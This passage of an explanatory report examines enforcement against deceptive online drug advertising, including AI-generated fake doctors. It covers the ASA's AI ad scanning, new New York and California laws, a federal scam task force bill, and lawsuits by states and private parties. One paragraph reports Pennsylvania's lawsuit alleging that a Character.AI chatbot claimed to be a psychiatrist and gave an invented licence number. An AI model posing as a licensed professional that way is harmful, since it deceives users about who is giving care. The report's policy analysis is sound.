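Between 2023 and 2025, the number of advertisements the ASA scanned rose about twentyfold, while the number changed or removed fell by 18%. Marketing Beat's *How the ASA used AI to monitor 28 million online ads* gives the removal totals for 2023 and 2024, and the ASA's *2025 objectives and KPIs* gives the 2025 figures.

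The scanning may still have worked. The totals include advertisements that the public complained about, and one ruling can persuade a whole industry to change its claims. After the ASA ruled against airlines in 2023 for calling themselves "sustainable" or "eco-friendly", it monitored about 140,000 advertisements and found only five clear breaches. The briefing note gives no comparable figure from before the rulings, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Airlines also have reputations to protect, while a founder who expects to close the company within a year may pay less attention to a ruling.

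The clearest change is that the ASA increased the share of its resources devoted to looking for problems itself from 5% in 2012 to 45% by the end of 2025, according to ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025*. Such searches are especially useful against invented doctors, whom customers are unlikely to report.

Britain's rules also make violations easier for its scanner to find. Companies there may not advertise prescription drugs to the public, and in 2025 the ASA ruled that this ban covers phrases such as "weight-loss injections" even when the advertisement names no drug. Software can search for those words, or for a picture of an injection pen, without having to verify a claim that someone lost 53 pounds.

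In the United States, where such advertising is legal, a scanner would have to work out which advertisements are false. It could still catch some of the worst. Checking names against state licence records would have flagged "Professor Albust Dongledore", and an image search might have found the originals of Medvi's before-and-after photographs.

### What happens after an advertisement is flagged

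A scanner might have saved most of the seven months between Futurism's article on Medvi and the FDA's first recorded check of medvi.io, but it would save a smaller share of a lawsuit. These figures are made up:

| Stage | Months without AI | Months with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the seller | 7 | 1 |
| Getting its documents | 4 | 4 |
| Reading them | 5 | 2 |
| Negotiating a settlement or going to court | 12 | 12 |
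| **Time to a binding order** | **28** | **19** |
| Collecting the money and paying refunds | 8 | 7 |

In this example, AI saves nine months, or about a third of the time it takes to get an order. It can sort documents once investigators have them, and the FDA has tried this in litigation. But it can't make a company hand over documents or agree to a settlement, or get a judge to hear the case sooner. Investigators still have to prove their case. AI might help match refunds to customers, but it can't recover money the founders have already spent.

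Better detection could lengthen the backlog. An agency that can close 40 cases a year will still close 40 if a scanner finds 200 schemes instead of 60. The scanner would instead help the agency choose better cases, especially if it also estimated how many people had seen each advertisement.

### New York, California and Congress

| | New York: AI performers | California: medical licences | US House: scam task force |
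|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since June 9, 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | A subcommittee approved the bill on September 1, 2026 |
| Penalty | $1,000 for a first violation, then $5,000 each | Court orders and existing penalties; each use of a banned term counts separately | None in the original text |
| Enforcer | Probably the state attorney general | Licensing boards | Ten federal bodies with their existing powers |
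| Reach | Advertisements that show artificial people | AI systems that imply a licensed human is giving the care | "Scams", which the original text doesn't define |

New York's law requires advertisers to disclose "conspicuously" that an advertisement contains a synthetic performer, but only if they actually know it does (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2025). A synthetic performer is a digitally created person whom viewers can't recognise as anyone real. Governor Kathy Hochul said the law would protect both creative workers and consumers (News 12 New York, 2026), which may explain why it covers harmless artificial models as well as fake doctors.

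A video of "Dr. Spencer Langford MD" seems to fit the definition. A face-swapped photograph might too, since a real person can count as a synthetic performer if software has made them unrecognisable, according to Croke Fairchild's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026).

How much a seller would have to pay is unclear. Reed Smith's *Fake performer, real penalty* notes that nobody knows yet how the state will count violations. A campaign of 5,000 advertisements could bring a penalty of about $25 million if each advertisement counts separately, or $1,000 if the whole campaign counts as one violation.

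Affiliate marketing may expose a larger gap. Croke Fairchild read the law as applying mainly to a company that makes advertisements for its own products. An affiliate who makes a fake-doctor video doesn't sell the drug, and the telehealth company that sells it may not have helped make the video or known what was in it. The law also exempts the media that carry the advertisement. So it is possible that nobody would owe a penalty for the video under this law, though a court might read the law more broadly.

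Opponents could also challenge the law as compelled speech. A December 2025 White House order directed the Justice Department to contest some state AI laws. By the end of August, Croke Fairchild knew of no major lawsuit against the law and no guidance from the attorney general.

California's law has a different gap, which is that it may not cover an AI-made doctor in a video for a weight-loss drug. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) bans terms in an AI system's advertising or functions that imply a licensed human is providing care through AI. A customer service bot that called itself a nurse would break this law, but the video advertises a drug, not an AI system. California's existing laws against falsely claiming a medical licence might be more useful here.

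Pennsylvania has tried that approach. In May 2026 its medical board sued the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot platform, over a character called "Emilie" that allegedly claimed to be a psychiatrist and gave an investigator an invented licence number. According to Cooley, a law firm, the company replies that its characters are fictional and that it tells users so in disclaimers. If the state wins, the ruling could make it harder, at least in Pennsylvania, for companies to rely on disclaimers when their chatbots pose as doctors.

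The U.S. House of Representatives' *Strategic Task Force on Scam Prevention Act* (2025) focuses on coordination. It would have the FTC and the Justice Department convene a task force, write a national strategy against scams and report to Congress within a year. The original text contains no new penalties or funding. It also doesn't include the FDA as a member of the task force, which would be a serious omission if it took on companies like Medvi.

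There is a good case for better coordination among federal agencies. Government auditors found in 2025 that they weren't working together against scams, and Representative Erin Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, says that no agency can see the whole picture. Representative Yvette Clarke replied that consumer protection needs agencies "equipped and ready to enforce", according to Bracken (2026), in *House advances bill putting ‘undermined’ FTC at center of scam-fighting efforts*. Her objection is hard to answer while the bill provides no funding. A task force could stop two agencies from investigating the same seller, but its member agencies would have to take staff from other work.

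Congress has paid more attention to organised crime abroad. On November 18 the House passed a separate bill against China-linked scam centres, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *House Passes Select Committee-Supported Legislation Cracking Down on China-Linked Scam Centers* (2026).

### Would a label have changed anything?

Medvi's disclaimer was in the small print on its website, which few people who saw a video on Facebook would have read. New York's law would require the disclosure in the advertisement itself, which is an improvement.

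It is less clear how many customers would change their minds. In the experiment by Meguellati and colleagues, advertisements lost much of their appeal when people recognised them as AI-made. If a label had a similar effect, a seller could lose many customers. But participants had to recognise the AI for themselves, and those who did may have been more sceptical to begin with. The study also measured which advertisement people preferred, not whether they believed a doctor had recommended a medicine.

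Research commissioned by the ASA found that a clear label at the start of an influencer's paid post, such as "Ad", was among the most effective ways to show people that the post was advertising. People may still believe a post when they know it is paid for, and the same may be true when a post carries a label about AI.

Many advertisers also ignore disclosure rules. When the ASA checked influencers' advertisements on Instagram and TikTok, 57% followed the rules and 34% had no disclosure. Compliance had risen from 35% in 2021, but that followed years of guidance from an active regulator. A seller willing to invent a doctor seems unlikely to comply more often than these influencers. If honest advertisers label their artificial actors and deceptive ones don't, customers may also come to trust unlabelled doctors more.

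An AI label doesn't make an invented customer's testimonial lawful under the FTC's reviews rule either, Croke Fairchild warns. New York's law may be useful mainly because it makes a violation easy to prove when an ad features an unlabelled AI doctor. The state would have to show that the performer was artificial and that the advertiser knew it, but not that the video misled anyone.

### State attorneys general

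States have a better chance of filling the gap because they already have the powers they need. The *AMG* and *Intuit* rulings limit the FTC, not the states, and many state laws allow refunds and penalties for a first offence. State attorneys general can demand documents much as the FTC does, and can sue without a vote of federal commissioners. They can also bring ordinary deception cases without relying on an AI law that the White House might challenge.

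Some states are expanding this work. Cleary Gottlieb's *State Attorneys General Increase Investigations in Response to Perceived Federal Gaps* (2026) describes increased funding for enforcement, especially in California and New York. California also set up a consumer agency in July 2026 under Rohit Chopra, a former head of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

The FAIR Act, which Cleary Gottlieb dates to February 2026, now lets New York's attorney general sue over "unfair" and "abusive" conduct as well as deception. That should help against a company that states its terms truthfully but makes cancelling exhausting. The act adds little against fake doctors and altered photographs, which the old law on deception already covered.

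In December 2025, Connecticut's attorney general sent cease-and-desist letters to weight-loss spas that had allegedly advertised "generic" GLP-1 injections or called compounded ones FDA-approved, according to Mintz's *The Old, the New, and the Unknown*. The state has also settled with sellers over similar claims. Spas with premises in Connecticut are easier to find than websites with addresses in other states.

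One state's order may protect only that state's residents. New York has about 6% of the US population, so if Medvi's 250,000 customers were spread evenly, about 15,000 would live there. A penalty of $1,000 for each would come to $15 million, enough to matter to a company with a $65 million profit. But the company could stop selling in New York and keep most of its business. Several states can avoid this by suing together, as they have in the Hims & Hers case. Agreeing on a case takes time, however, and the states may still choose a large defendant.

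### Customers, competitors and journalists

Private plaintiffs can go to court without waiting for an agency. The first text-message lawsuit against Medvi came in May 2025, nine months before the FDA's letter. But lawyers who work for a share of the winnings choose cases that pay. Spam laws set a fixed sum for each message, so a lawyer can estimate the award in advance. A customer who believed a fake doctor and then got a drug that worked has a much less certain claim.

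Arbitration clauses can block many of these cases. An online seller's terms may require customers to bring disputes to a private arbitrator one at a time. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court barred states from adopting a general rule against arbitration clauses that prohibit class actions. Few people will pursue a $250 claim alone, and few lawyers will take it. These clauses don't bind an attorney general, who never agreed to them, or someone who received spam but never bought anything.

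Competitors have a stronger reason to sue, and they often know the product well enough to spot a false claim. A federal law, the Lanham Act, lets them sue over false advertising, and a judge can order the ads to stop before trial. But an honest two-person company probably can't afford such a case. Drug makers can, but they also profit from removing compounded drugs that are advertised honestly, so the cases they choose may not serve customers' interests.

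Neither type of lawsuit works well against a seller with no assets. The FTC may still want an order that binds the founders, as it did with HCG Diet Direct, even when it can't collect any money. A lawyer who is paid a share of the money recovered doesn't have that reason to sue.

Self-regulation can be quicker and cheaper than going to court. In the United States, the National Advertising Division reviews national advertisements, usually after a competitor complains, and asks companies to change misleading claims. Taking part is voluntary. If a company refuses, the division can refer it to the FTC, which adds to the agency's caseload. Neither the division nor the ASA can fine companies. The ASA relies on platforms to remove advertisements and on bodies with legal powers, such as Britain's medicines regulator, to deal with companies that won't cooperate.

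Journalists were the fastest to act against Medvi, and neither Futurism nor Business Insider needed a subpoena. But a news article can't force a company to change, and the names of Medvi's invented customers later reappeared on its website with new faces. The press also tends to notice companies that are unusually large or strange, so it might never investigate a seller with 1,500 customers and a believable fake doctor.
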